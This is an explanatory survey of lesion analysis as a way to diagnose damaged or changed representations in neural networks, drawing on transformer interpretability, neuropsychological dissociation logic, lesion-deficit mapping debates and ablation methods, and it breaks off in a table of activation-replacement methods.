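# Diagnosing damaged or changed representations in neural networks by lesion analysis

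## What is a damaged representation, and what is a lesion study?

Lesion analysis of neural networks is a family of methods in which an experimenter disables part of a trained network and records the errors that follow. Neuropsychologists have long reasoned this way about brain injury. When a stroke destroys some tissue, the patient loses some abilities and keeps others, and the pattern suggests what the tissue did. Researchers studying artificial networks can choose the injury, repeat it and undo it. They mostly do so to learn what the parts of a healthy network contribute.

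The same experiments might also help diagnose damage. A hardware fault, compression or further training can remove or change part of what a network in use has learned, and its operator may notice only that its answers have become worse. If lesion experiments had established which errors follow damage to which part, the operator might be able to use the errors to identify the part that has changed. Whether this works depends partly on how we define a part, a representation and an error.

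### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which work with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are learned during training and then stay the same from one input to the next. The network uses them to compute new activations for each input.

Processing begins with a split of the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum of activations at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: every layer reads from it by multiplying it with a matrix, and writes to it by adding a result. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this to a stream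 x:

x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)
x″ = x′ + (output of the feed-forward layer)

Attention heads move information between token positions. For each position j, a head computes a value v_j = W_V x_j. It then takes a weighted average of these values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i. The query and key matrices produce the weights A, so they determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In many current models it has three matrices (gate, up and down), and the down matrix writes the result back to the stream. After the final layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is usually chosen as the next token.

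*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Activity representing "Dallas" led to activity representing "Texas", which combined with activity representing "capital" to produce "Austin". The network computes its prediction at the last token, "is", whose embedding contains nothing about Dallas. Only attention heads can move information between tokens, so at least one head must have carried something forward from the position of "Dallas". The intermediate result, "Texas", appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A fault can destroy an intermediate result like this and leave no visible trace except a wrong word.

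### When internal activity counts as a representation

Machine-learning papers often call any activations between input and output a representation. A stricter definition is more useful for diagnosis, in which a pattern of internal activations represents something if it carries information about that thing and later parts of the network use the information.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the information condition exact with a standard quantity, mutual information:

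I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

Here R is the internal state, z is the feature of interest (for example, which U.S. state Dallas is in), and H is entropy, the average surprise in a variable's value. If knowing z does not lower the entropy of R, I is zero and R carries no information about z. Researchers usually test for information by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict z from the activations.

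A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, which is the second condition. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. Evidence of use has to come from intervention, which means changing the state and checking whether behaviour changes as the supposed content predicts. The Dallas case passes this test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, replacing the "Texas" activity with "California" activity changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is much stronger evidence than a garbled answer would have been.

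Probes can find information that a network does not use, and this happens often enough to matter. When *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with interventions on the same network, the interventions identified only a small number of locations where the information was causally relevant. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a related result by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties from a network's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour. How well a probe could find a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the same gap in the human visual system, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the system, but only some of those parts predict how people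 categorise it.

Some researchers count a pattern as a representation even if the network doesn't use it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish work that treats representations as information, as usable information and as information in actual use, and they regard these approaches as suited to different projects. The third is fairly clearly the right one for explaining errors. If no later part of the network uses a pattern, losing it changes no answers, so studying errors could never detect the loss.

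### Three ways to fail

A representation can fail because its information is gone. Suppose the weights that produce the "Texas" activity now produce the same output for every city. Later layers can no longer distinguish Texas from California, and the network may output a frequently mentioned capital instead. No probe could recover the state from that activity. But a failed probe does not prove that the information is gone because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the probe may have been designed for the wrong format. This makes it harder to prove that information is missing than to prove that it is present.

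A model can also retain information but stop using it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that further training made models much worse at one type of story, yet probes still found nearly all of the relevant information in the activations. The models then relearned the lost skill from fewer examples than a control model needed, as one would expect if the training had mostly cut off access to the information without removing it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), models trained to avoid saying a secret word still carried recoverable traces of it.

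In the remaining case, the information is present and in use, but it now means something else to the parts that read it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses, who reaches to one side of an object although the visual system has good information about where things are. Yetman gives the similar example of a person who reliably gets lost because they have aligned an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round.

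The structure of a transformer shows how this could happen inside a network. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream would not change the network's behaviour if every matrix that interacts with it were rotated to match. The numbers in the stream therefore have no meaning apart from the matrices that write and read them. Rotating the stream at one point without adjusting the later matrices would leave all the information recoverable but still ruin the answer.

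A representation can change its meaning without being faulty. Baker and colleagues stress that training can give an existing representation a new role, and problems arise when some parts of the network still read it in the old way. An undamaged network can also misrepresent its inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains a small network's wrong output by an internal state that marks two different inputs as the same. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of damage unless we can compare it with the answer of a reference model, which is an intact or earlier copy of the network.

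Any of these failures could make the model answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas question. Telling them apart takes at least two measurements, one of what the activations contain and one of what happens when somebody changes them.

### What damages or changes a deployed network

Damage here means an unplanned loss or corruption. The simplest example is a bit flip in memory, where radiation, a worn memory cell or an attacker changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. In a common 16-bit number format, a single flip can change a weight from 0.5 to 32,768. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or deleting some of them (pruning). Fine-tuning continues training on new examples and may overwrite what the model learned earlier. Editing changes selected weights directly, usually to replace one fact, and may disturb other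 facts stored nearby.

Compression, fine-tuning and editing are deliberate changes, so only their side effects count as damage. These side effects can be hard to see from outside the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the raw activations stayed almost parallel while the finer features extracted from them diverged considerably.

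Errors may also rise because the inputs have changed, even though every weight is intact. For example, customers may begin to write in another language, or a supplier may change the layout of its invoices. The prism glasses are, strictly speaking, another example, since they alter the light that enters the eye and leave the visual system as it was. An operator can check for this by running a stored set of old inputs through both the current network and the reference model, with the same software and no random sampling. If the answers still agree, a change in the inputs becomes the more likely explanation, though a small test set can miss damage that affects only rare questions.

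### Lesions, symptoms and error profiles

A lesion is a deliberate removal or disturbance of a component. A component is any part that an experimenter can disturb separately, such as a unit, a weight matrix, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in activation space. Machine-learning papers usually call the removal "ablation", a word that Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed from biology in the 1970s.

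Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, offer a clear example. They select one weight matrix W in one layer and set a random share s of its entries to zero:

W̃ = W ⊙ M, where each M_ij is 1 with probability 1 − s and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With s = 0.25 the lesion removes about a quarter of the weights, and with s = 1 it removes all of them. The lesioned model then answers a fixed set of prompts, and an automatic scorer checks each response for 21 symptoms adapted from clinical tests of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

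A symptom is one defined type of error, such as repeating text in a loop or drifting off topic, scored as present or absent in each response. A network's error profile lists the rate of each symptom. Symptom burden is the average number of symptoms per response, which equals the sum of the rates in the profile. If one model loops in 60% of its responses and drifts in 10%, and another loops in 10% and drifts in 60%, both have a burden of 0.7. Judged by burden alone, they would seem equally impaired, but the difference in their symptoms might help to identify what went wrong in each.

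Lesion results need careful interpretation even before they are used for diagnosis. Zeroing weights can put a network into internal states that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors may come as much from those unfamiliar states as from the loss of the component's normal function. Roll and colleagues therefore treat a lesion profile as a controlled stress test and do not infer a component's normal function directly from it.

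### The forward and the inverse question

Lesion experiments answer the forward question: which errors does a known lesion cause? Diagnosis poses the inverse question: which damage produced the errors observed?

Suppose a network answers the Dallas question with exactly two components. Component A turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and component B turns "Texas" into "Austin". An experimenter lesions A, then restores it and lesions B. The network answers wrongly both times, and she has fully answered the forward question for this prompt. A colleague then gives her a faulty copy of the network, which also answers wrongly, without telling her what happened to it. Either lesion would explain the wrong answer, so she cannot determine from her experiments which one the copy has.

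Asking more questions of the same kind may not help. If A multiplies its signal x by a, and B multiplies what it receives by b, the output is abx. Halving a has the same effect on the output as halving b, so we can't tell from the output which one was halved, whatever x is.

Other questions can help, if they depend on one component alone:

| Lesion | Which state is Dallas in? | What is the capital of Texas? | What is the capital of the state containing Dallas? |
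|---|---|---|---|
| None | correct | correct | correct |
| Component A | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Component B | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Link from A to B | correct | correct | wrong |

The catalogue would have no entry for the pattern in the bottom row if the experimenter had not thought to lesion the link between the components. A catalogue of lesions supports a diagnosis only to the extent that it covers the damage that can occur. In a real transformer, there is also no guarantee that any question depends on a single component.

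Probability theory puts the gap in general terms. For a lesion L and observed errors E,

P(L | E) = P(E | L) P(L) / P(E)

Forward experiments estimate P(E | L), the chance of the errors given the lesion. Diagnosis requires the inverse, P(L | E), the chance of the lesion given the errors, which also depends on how common each kind of damage is and how often other damage causes the same errors. If part B of a network had four times as many weights as part A, and random bit flips were equally harmful in either, a fault in B would be four times as likely as one in A, even though both faults produced identical errors.

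The ambiguity also arises in human patients. A long-standing model of picture naming has two stages, one that selects a word by its meaning and one that assembles its sounds. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* that, under this model, many errors can be attributed to one stage or the other. Saying "dog" for a cat suggests trouble with word selection, and saying "mat" suggests trouble with sounds. But a patient who says nothing may have severe damage to either stage.

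Large networks seem to show something similar. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) is a forward study in which known lesions to a picture-naming model produced error profiles much like those of individual stroke survivors. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) then addressed the inverse question. A second network estimated the lesion from the errors, and the researchers applied the estimated lesion to a fresh copy of the model. Estimates with the wrong layer reproduced the original error profile about as often as estimates with the right one. Most likely, lesions in different layers can cause the same errors, although the researchers do not rule out a shortcoming in their method.

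Some of the ambiguity may come from the scoring. An error profile records how often each type of error occurs, but not which questions produced the errors. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, by the same group, points out that a model can match a patient's error proportions exactly while failing on an unrelated set of pictures. Two lesions with identical profiles might therefore affect different items.

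## How does neuropsychology infer damage from errors, and does the logic hold in small networks?

Neuropsychologists spend much of their time inferring damage from a patient's errors, but they can rarely check their conclusions because nobody recorded what the damaged tissue did before the injury. With a small artificial network, an experimenter can train the network, remove a known part, and test whether the same reasoning identifies that part from the network's errors.

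### Single and double dissociations

A patient shows a single dissociation when she fails at one task and performs normally on another. The damage may have struck a part that only the failed task needs, or the failed task may simply be harder. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, illustrates the second possibility with experiments that Karl Lashley described in 1930. Damage to more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, made rats much worse at running a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of the cortex.

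Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test in 1955. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task A and spares B, while another impairs B and spares A. A difference in difficulty cannot produce this pattern alone. Suppose both tasks depend on one resource, r, and having more of it never makes performance worse. Patient 1 has an amount r₁ left and patient 2 has r₂. If patient 1 does better on A, then r₁ must be larger than r₂, and it follows that patient 1 does at least as well on B:

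f_A(r₁) > f_A(r₂) implies f_B(r₁) ≥ f_B(r₂)

If patient 1 in fact does worse on B, the two tasks cannot depend on r alone.

After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could no longer store new events in long-term memory, though his short-term memory was intact. A model in which everything passes through short-term memory before reaching long-term memory can explain this, since the surgery may have destroyed only the later stage. But Shallice and Warrington later described KF, a patient with very poor short-term memory who could still learn new material normally. This is hard to explain if information can reach long-term memory only through short-term memory.

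Davies sets out several assumptions we need in order to infer the structure of a healthy mind from such cases. The mind must consist of somewhat independent components. Damage can impair or delete components but must not create new ones. The undamaged components must work as before, except where they depend on what was lost. Finally, all healthy people must share the same basic arrangement of components. This last assumption lets us use the same functions f_A and f_B for both patients in the derivation above. Without it, HM and KF might differ because their memories worked differently before they were injured.

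A patient who finds a new way to do an old task doesn't necessarily violate these assumptions. As Davies points out, the new strategy may only use intact components differently. The patient's scores can still be misleading, because the loss of a component no longer causes the patient to fail the task. In large transformers, the remaining components can similarly compensate for a missing one within a single forward pass.

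### Why one lesion can cause several kinds of error

Neuropsychologists also reason from syndromes, which are groups of symptoms that regularly occur together. In deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, patients make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". They usually find concrete words easier to read than abstract ones.

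The most prosaic explanation, according to Plaut and Shallice (1993) in *Deep Dyslexia*, is damage to two parts, one that recognises the shapes of words and another that handles their meanings. Strokes might damage both because the parts lie close together or share a blood supply. This leaves some errors unexplained, such as the frequent ones that resemble the printed word in both appearance and meaning ("shirt" read as "skirt").

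Hinton and Sejnowski found an early hint of a different explanation in 1986. They trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words, then removed single units from its middle layer. Only 1.4% of the responses became wrong, but 59% of these errors were the exact meaning of another word. These other words resembled the correct one in spelling or meaning more often than expected by chance.

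Hinton and Shallice studied this systematically in *Lesioning an Attractor Network* (1991). Their network learned 40 short words, eight each from five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. It had four groups of units:

- 28 letter units, each standing for one letter in one position;
- 40 intermediate units;
- 68 meaning units, each standing for a feature such as "has legs" or "found on farms";
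- 60 clean-up units, which received activity from the meaning units and sent activity back to them.

Activity ran from letters through the intermediate units to meanings, then circulated between the meaning and clean-up units. To keep the network small, the researchers included only about 3,300 connections, a random quarter of those possible between layers. They presented a word, let every unit update seven times, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error in the last three updates. After about 1,000 passes through the list, every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its correct value.

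They then lesioned the network by removing random units, removing random connections between two groups of units, or adding random noise to the weights. They repeated each type of lesion ten times at each of several severities. A damaged network rarely produces a word's exact meaning, so they counted a word as the response if the cosine similarity between the output and that word's meaning exceeded 0.8 and was at least 0.05 higher than for any other word. Otherwise they scored the trial as an omission.

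They classified wrong responses by comparing them with the printed word:

| Response to CAT | Shares a letter in position | Same category | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| cot | yes | no | visual |
| dog | no | yes | semantic |
| rat | yes | yes | mixed |
| mug | no | no | other |

Lesions of nearly every type and location produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance. The only exception was removing connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which did the least harm. Even damage confined to the clean-up system, well away from the letters, produced more visual errors than expected by chance.

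Some mixed errors would arise by coincidence, because a visual error sometimes lands on a word of the same category. Of all possible word pairs, a share v = 0.36 looked alike and a share s = 0.18 belonged to the same category. If a lesion causes V purely visual and S purely semantic errors by independent processes, the expected number of mixed errors is about

M = V · s/(1 − s) + S · v/(1 − v)

With 41 purely visual and 16 purely semantic errors, for example, we should expect about 18 mixed ones. The network made more mixed errors than expected after all but one type of lesion, so similarity in spelling and similarity in meaning were acting together.

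Plaut and Shallice explain this with attractors, which are stable patterns of activity that a network settles into. The letters first produce a rough pattern across the meaning units, and the clean-up units then pull it towards the meaning of a known word. Any starting pattern within the region around a meaning is pulled to that meaning. Networks tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so CAT and COT start near each other and the clean-up units have to separate them. Meanings that share many features, such as those of cats and dogs, also lie close together.

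A one-dimensional version shows why the location of the damage matters so little. Suppose "cat" is at 0 and "cot" is at 1, with a boundary at 0.5, and the printed word CAT starts at 0.4. In a healthy network it drifts to 0. Damage to the early connections might move the starting point to 0.6. Damage to the clean-up units might leave the starting point at 0.4 but move the boundary to 0.3. In both cases the network outputs "cot", so we can't tell from the error alone which part failed.

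Attractors may affect healthy readers too. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) found that a network of this kind reproduced a paradoxical pattern of errors that people make when reading degraded print. Characteristic reading errors can therefore come from poor input, without any damage to the reader.

The errors in the 1991 network gave some information about the site of the damage. Damage near the letters caused relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings relatively more semantic ones. The trials without a response were more informative. When Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network read 40% of words correctly. When they removed 30% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units, it read 35% correctly. Although accuracy was similar, on trials without a response the output was closest to the correct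 category 92% of the time after the clean-up lesion and only 48% after the lesion near the letters (chance was 20%). On these trials, the clean-up lesion had left most of the information about the word in place, but the network could no longer turn it into a response.

### Double dissociations without a module for each task

Hinton and Shallice's network also produced a dissociation that could mislead a neuropsychologist. After lesions to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network read 75% of the food words correctly, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. A neuropsychologist who saw this in a patient might propose a separate store for food words, but Hinton and Shallice had not built one into the network. The effect did not appear after any other lesion, and it was absent when they trained a second network that differed only in its random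 starting weights.

This result contradicts the assumption that all healthy systems share the same arrangement. Both networks had the same architecture and vocabulary, and both read perfectly before the damage, but the same lesion affected them differently. This suggests that a catalogue of lesions made on one trained network may not apply to another trained from scratch, even on the same data. Lesions made on a reference model are a much better basis for diagnosis.

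Plaut and Shallice found a more systematic double dissociation when they added abstract words. Most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words better, but one known patient, CAV, read abstract words better. Separate stores of meaning, one for concrete words and one for abstract words, would explain both kinds of patient. Plaut and Shallice instead used one set of meaning units for all the words. They gave concrete words roughly four times as many active features as abstract ones, to reflect the idea that we know more about what a table is like than about what justice is like.

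Damage to the pathway from letters to meanings left the network better at concrete words than abstract ones. The many features of a concrete word support one another, so the clean-up units can reconstruct its meaning even when the damaged pathway gives them a poor start. Abstract words have fewer such features and depend more on a good start from the letters. Severe damage to the clean-up system had the opposite effect, as Plaut and Shallice had already reported in 1991 in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, because concrete words rely more on that system.

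An observer could correctly infer from this that the two lesions had struck different parts of the network, but it would be wrong to call them the concrete part and the abstract part, since both kinds of word use both. The correct label may matter less for diagnosis than for a theory of the mind. If experiments on this network had already linked the abstract-word advantage to severe clean-up damage, that advantage would be useful evidence about a faulty copy, whereas reasoning from the names of the tasks would put the damage in the wrong place.

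Network size also affects whether the logic holds. Bullinaria and Chater (1995) trained networks on a rule with exceptions, much like regular and irregular verbs in English. In small networks, random damage sometimes hurt the exceptions more and sometimes the regular items, which looks like a double dissociation. In larger networks, damage consistently hurt the exceptions more, leaving only a single dissociation.

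A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose N units contribute equally to a task and damage removes each one with probability q. The random variation in the loss, relative to its average, is

√((1 − q) / (qN))

With q = 0.1, this is about 67% for 20 units and 7% for 2,000. Chance alone can therefore easily impair one task more than another in the small network, while damage to the large one should impair two tasks about equally if they use the same units in the same way. But the calculation applies to scattered damage, and removing one particular component of a large network can still have effects that do not average out.

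The method of simulating damage can also affect which dissociation appears. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) compares five methods: cutting connections, removing units, adding noise to weights, adding noise to activations, and multiplying all weights by a number between 0 and 1. Earlier researchers often treated the choice as unimportant. Bullinaria and Chater, for example, attributed the differences between their own five methods to chance.

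Lambon Ralph and colleagues had argued otherwise in 2007. In their model of object knowledge, cutting connections impaired naming about equally for all objects, as happens in semantic dementia. Adding noise to the weights impaired naming more for animals than for tools and other artefacts, as happens in some patients after herpes encephalitis, a brain infection. On this account, the two diseases could affect the same region but cause different errors because they damage it differently.

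Guest and colleagues tried to replicate the result twice and succeeded once. They traced the discrepancy to differences in how often features occurred together in each category of training examples and how many features the objects in each category had. When they trained the network on an older set of examples and cut its connections, artefacts became harder to name than animals, the reverse of the pattern in the patients with encephalitis. In a second model, which carries out everyday sequences of actions, four of the five methods had equivalent effects and only scaling the weights differed. This model's behaviour after damage did not depend on the kind of statistical regularity that mattered in the first model.

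An error profile can therefore reflect the location of the damage, its type and the statistics of the training data. Someone who has only cut connections may misread the errors of a network whose weights have become noisy, even if the cuts were in the same place as the noise.

Jonas and Kording extended the argument beyond neural networks in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, testing whether it could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. About 1,560 of the removals had no visible effect, and about as many stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, which would make some of the transistors "Donkey Kong transistors" by the logic of lesion analysis. But no transistor is specific to a game. The transistors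 perform basic operations such as addition, and one game happened to need an operation that the others did not.

The result is strong evidence against using lesions to explain how the chip works, but weaker evidence against using them to diagnose faults. If a faulty chip runs everything except Donkey Kong, the transistors whose loss has that effect are a sensible place to start looking. The test also has little bearing on gradual damage, because a microprocessor lacks the graded, overlapping representations that allow a neural network to get slightly worse.

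### An inference to the best explanation

These counterexamples show that a double dissociation does not prove that separate modules exist, although Teuber once described it as what "conclusive proof" required. Davies argues that neuropsychologists neither have nor need a special rule of deduction, so one can still count as evidence. Like other scientists, they observe a pattern, compare the theories that might explain it, and favour the one that explains it best given everything else they know. On this view, network models are valuable because they add rival explanations that researchers would otherwise have missed.

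Bayes' theorem can express part of the comparison. For two explanations, M₁ and M₂, and a dissociation E,

P(M₁ | E) / P(M₂ | E) = [P(E | M₁) / P(E | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

Showing that M₂ can produce E establishes only that P(E | M₂) is greater than zero, not that it is as large as P(E | M₁). A dissociation would still be good evidence for separate parts if shared machinery produced it in one of every thousand lesions, but weak evidence if shared machinery produced it in one of every three.

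This answers the charge of bad logic, but it also makes a dissociation harder to use as evidence, because its strength now depends on how often the rival explanations would produce the same pattern. Researchers can mostly only guess at that frequency in patients, but they can estimate it in an artificial network by lesioning many sites in several ways and repeating the experiment on retrained networks. The advantage for food words would have looked impressive after ten lesions of one network, but training one more network undermined it.

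Davies adds that knowing where two patients' lesions are can make a double dissociation between them more persuasive. But linking deficits to places in the brain raises its own problems.

### Damage that strikes several areas together

To locate a function in the brain, researchers often collect scans from many patients, divide the brain into small cubes called voxels, and test whether patients with damage at each voxel are more likely to have a certain deficit. Testing each voxel separately can mislead when damage isn't random. Strokes follow blood vessels, so areas that share a vessel tend to be damaged together.

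Suppose damage to either half of an area A causes a deficit, and damage to a neighbouring area B has no effect. Five patients have damage to the left half of A, five to the right half, and all ten also have damage to B because of how the blood vessels run. Ten other patients have damage elsewhere and no deficit. Each half of A is intact in five of the ten affected patients, whereas B is damaged in all ten and in none of the others. A voxel-by-voxel test will therefore find the strongest association in B, even though damage there doesn't cause the deficit.

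Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured this displacement using real scans from 581 stroke patients and simulated deficits. For each of 90,469 voxels, they assigned a deficit to every patient with damage there and tested whether the standard analysis could locate that voxel. The analysis misplaced the centre of the inferred region, and the errors tended to follow the branches of the blood supply. In a more realistic simulation, damage to at least a fifth of either of two distant areas caused the deficit 90% of the time. The inferred region lay mostly outside both areas, and its centre was in a different lobe.

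Studying more patients does not solve the problem, because they all have the same arrangement of vessels. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, distinguish this problem from that of several areas sharing a function. Researchers who overlook shared function may miss some areas or need more data, but what they find will mostly be in the right place. If they overlook the structure of the damage, they make errors that replication reinforces. Xu and colleagues recommend models that consider all voxels together, which can learn that damage to B is associated with the deficit only because it accompanies damage to A. These models need a lot of data and can't separate the effects of two voxels that are always damaged together.

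Researchers who lesion an artificial network can avoid this bias by choosing lesion sites independently. The bias returns when the evidence comes from natural faults. If a failing memory chip always corrupts two adjacent weight matrices, researchers can't tell from such failures which matrix caused the errors, but they could by lesioning each matrix separately.

### One map for many disorders

Patients with the same symptom often have lesions in different places. Researchers developed lesion network mapping around 2015 to explain this, on the theory that the scattered lesions disrupt one network of connected areas. They look up each lesion in a reference map of connectivity, which records how strongly activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together in healthy people. They then look for regions connected to most of the lesions. More than 200 papers have used the method, and clinical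 trials have used its results to choose targets for brain stimulation.

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that the published maps for addiction, migraine, schizophrenia and several other conditions looked alike. They reduced the basic procedure to a short formula. Let C be the reference matrix, whose row i lists the connections of region i to every other region. Let m_s be a row vector that marks the lesion of patient s. The map is then

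Σ_s m_s C

The method adds up the rows of C that match the lesions. If the lesions together hit every region once, the sum includes every row, so each region's value is its total connectivity with the rest of the brain and contains no information about the symptom. A region that is strongly connected to most others will therefore score highly whichever disorder the patients have.

The convergence occurs even when lesions cover only part of the brain. In simulations with 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, the resulting map correlated at more than 0.62 with total connectivity. For the published schizophrenia map, the correlation was 0.97. The researchers also replaced lesions that disrupt a person's sense of controlling their own actions with randomly located ones, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median correlation between the original map and the random ones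 was 0.84.

A similar problem can arise when we compare a faulty language model with a catalogue of lesions. If most kinds of damage make a model repeat itself, a catalogue entry that includes repetition will match almost any faulty model. The match is informative only if it is closer than the matches we would get from random damage of similar severity.

Supporters of lesion network mapping say they already make comparisons of this kind. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method extensively, reanalysed their data after the critique and concluded that the findings were specific to each disorder. They argue that Martijn van den Heuvel's group left out the tests that compare one disorder's lesions with those of others. Van den Heuvel replies that no extra test can solve the problem, because every map still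 comes from the same matrix. His group had also compared 78 maps with maps from random synthetic lesions, and 70 did not differ significantly, even by a lenient standard.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a corrected method in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. They move the lesions to random places 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and degree of overlap. A region counts only if the real lesions connect to it more consistently than the displaced ones do. Highly connected regions therefore need stronger evidence than others, whereas the older method often applied one threshold to the whole brain.

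With this correction, lesions that cause visual deficits were linked mainly to the visual cortex, lesions that cause amnesia to the hippocampus and cingulate cortex, and lesions that cause stuttering to the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. No regions remained for migraine, for randomly generated lesions or for a mixture of lesions from different disorders. The last two results are the most reassuring, because a method that finds a network in random lesions is clearly detecting something other than the effects of a disorder. The migraine result is harder to interpret because the data included only 11 migraine lesions.

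The preprint also separates related conditions by removing what their maps share. For three kinds of working-memory task, using sites of brain activity instead of lesions, this reduced the correlations between maps from 0.71–0.80 to zero. Much of that reduction probably comes from the procedure itself, since subtracting what maps share necessarily makes them less alike. The remaining differences are better evidence because they made sense. For example, the map for remembering faces included an area known to respond to faces. The correlations with independent maps for the expected terms were positive but small, between 0.13 and 0.33.

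The two groups' results agree more than their conclusions do. Both find that many lesion maps contain little beyond the general pattern of connectivity, but 8 of the 78 maps passed the critics' test against synthetic lesions. It seems likely that some maps contain information about a particular disorder and that the original method could not reliably show which ones.

Predicting the deficits of new patients would test the approach more directly than comparing maps. A 2020 study found that the approach could not predict deficits after stroke, although the method's defenders have replied that the study used a different variant. Aaron Boes, one of the developers, says in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* that his laboratory often finds the maps improve predictions.

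## How are parts of a network lesioned, and how is each part's contribution measured?

Anyone who lesions an artificial network has to decide what to put in place of the removed part, and one choice can do several times as much harm as another. They also have to work out how much of the harm each component accounts for, which is difficult when several components can do the same job.

### Early experiments on image networks

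Several groups lesioned image classifiers in the late 2010s. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend most on selective units, which respond strongly to one class of image and weakly to the rest. They scored each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. They then held each unit at zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no relation to the harm (a rank correlation of 0.095). In one that classified small photographs, removing the more selective units tended to do less harm (−0.428). What a unit responded to was therefore a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

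Overall accuracy may have hidden part of the effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that some single units mattered a lot for particular classes. To check whether units were special, the researchers also randomly rotated a layer's activations, so that each new direction mixed many units, and removed those directions instead. Removing units had effects that were more concentrated on a few classes than removing random directions did, but units were only slightly more important for overall accuracy.

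Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that removing different units from a small digit classifier, which was 94.6% accurate, had very different effects. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points. Removing another mainly affected the digit 1. Removing a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Removing two units together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that some units were partly redundant.

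The same researchers also lesioned VGG-19, a much larger image network, and then retrained it. One round of retraining repaired most of the harm, even with up to 80% of a layer's filters missing. A network that has kept training since it was damaged may therefore no longer show the original symptoms.

These studies mostly set activations or weights to zero, usually one component at a time. Later researchers have looked for replacement values that disturb the rest of the network less, and for ways to measure what components contribute in combination.

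### Replacing an activation

Let A(x) be the activation of a component A when the network processes input x. Let M_A(x, a) be the network's output when an experimenter replaces that activation with a and lets the later layers compute as usual. The main methods, which Li and Janson (2024) review in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, differ in their choice of a:

| Method | Replacement a | Question it answers |
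|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean ablation | average of A over many inputs | What happens if it always gives its average output? |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), for a random input x′ | What happens if it responds to the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one detail changed | How much does the answer depend on what the component carries about that detail? |
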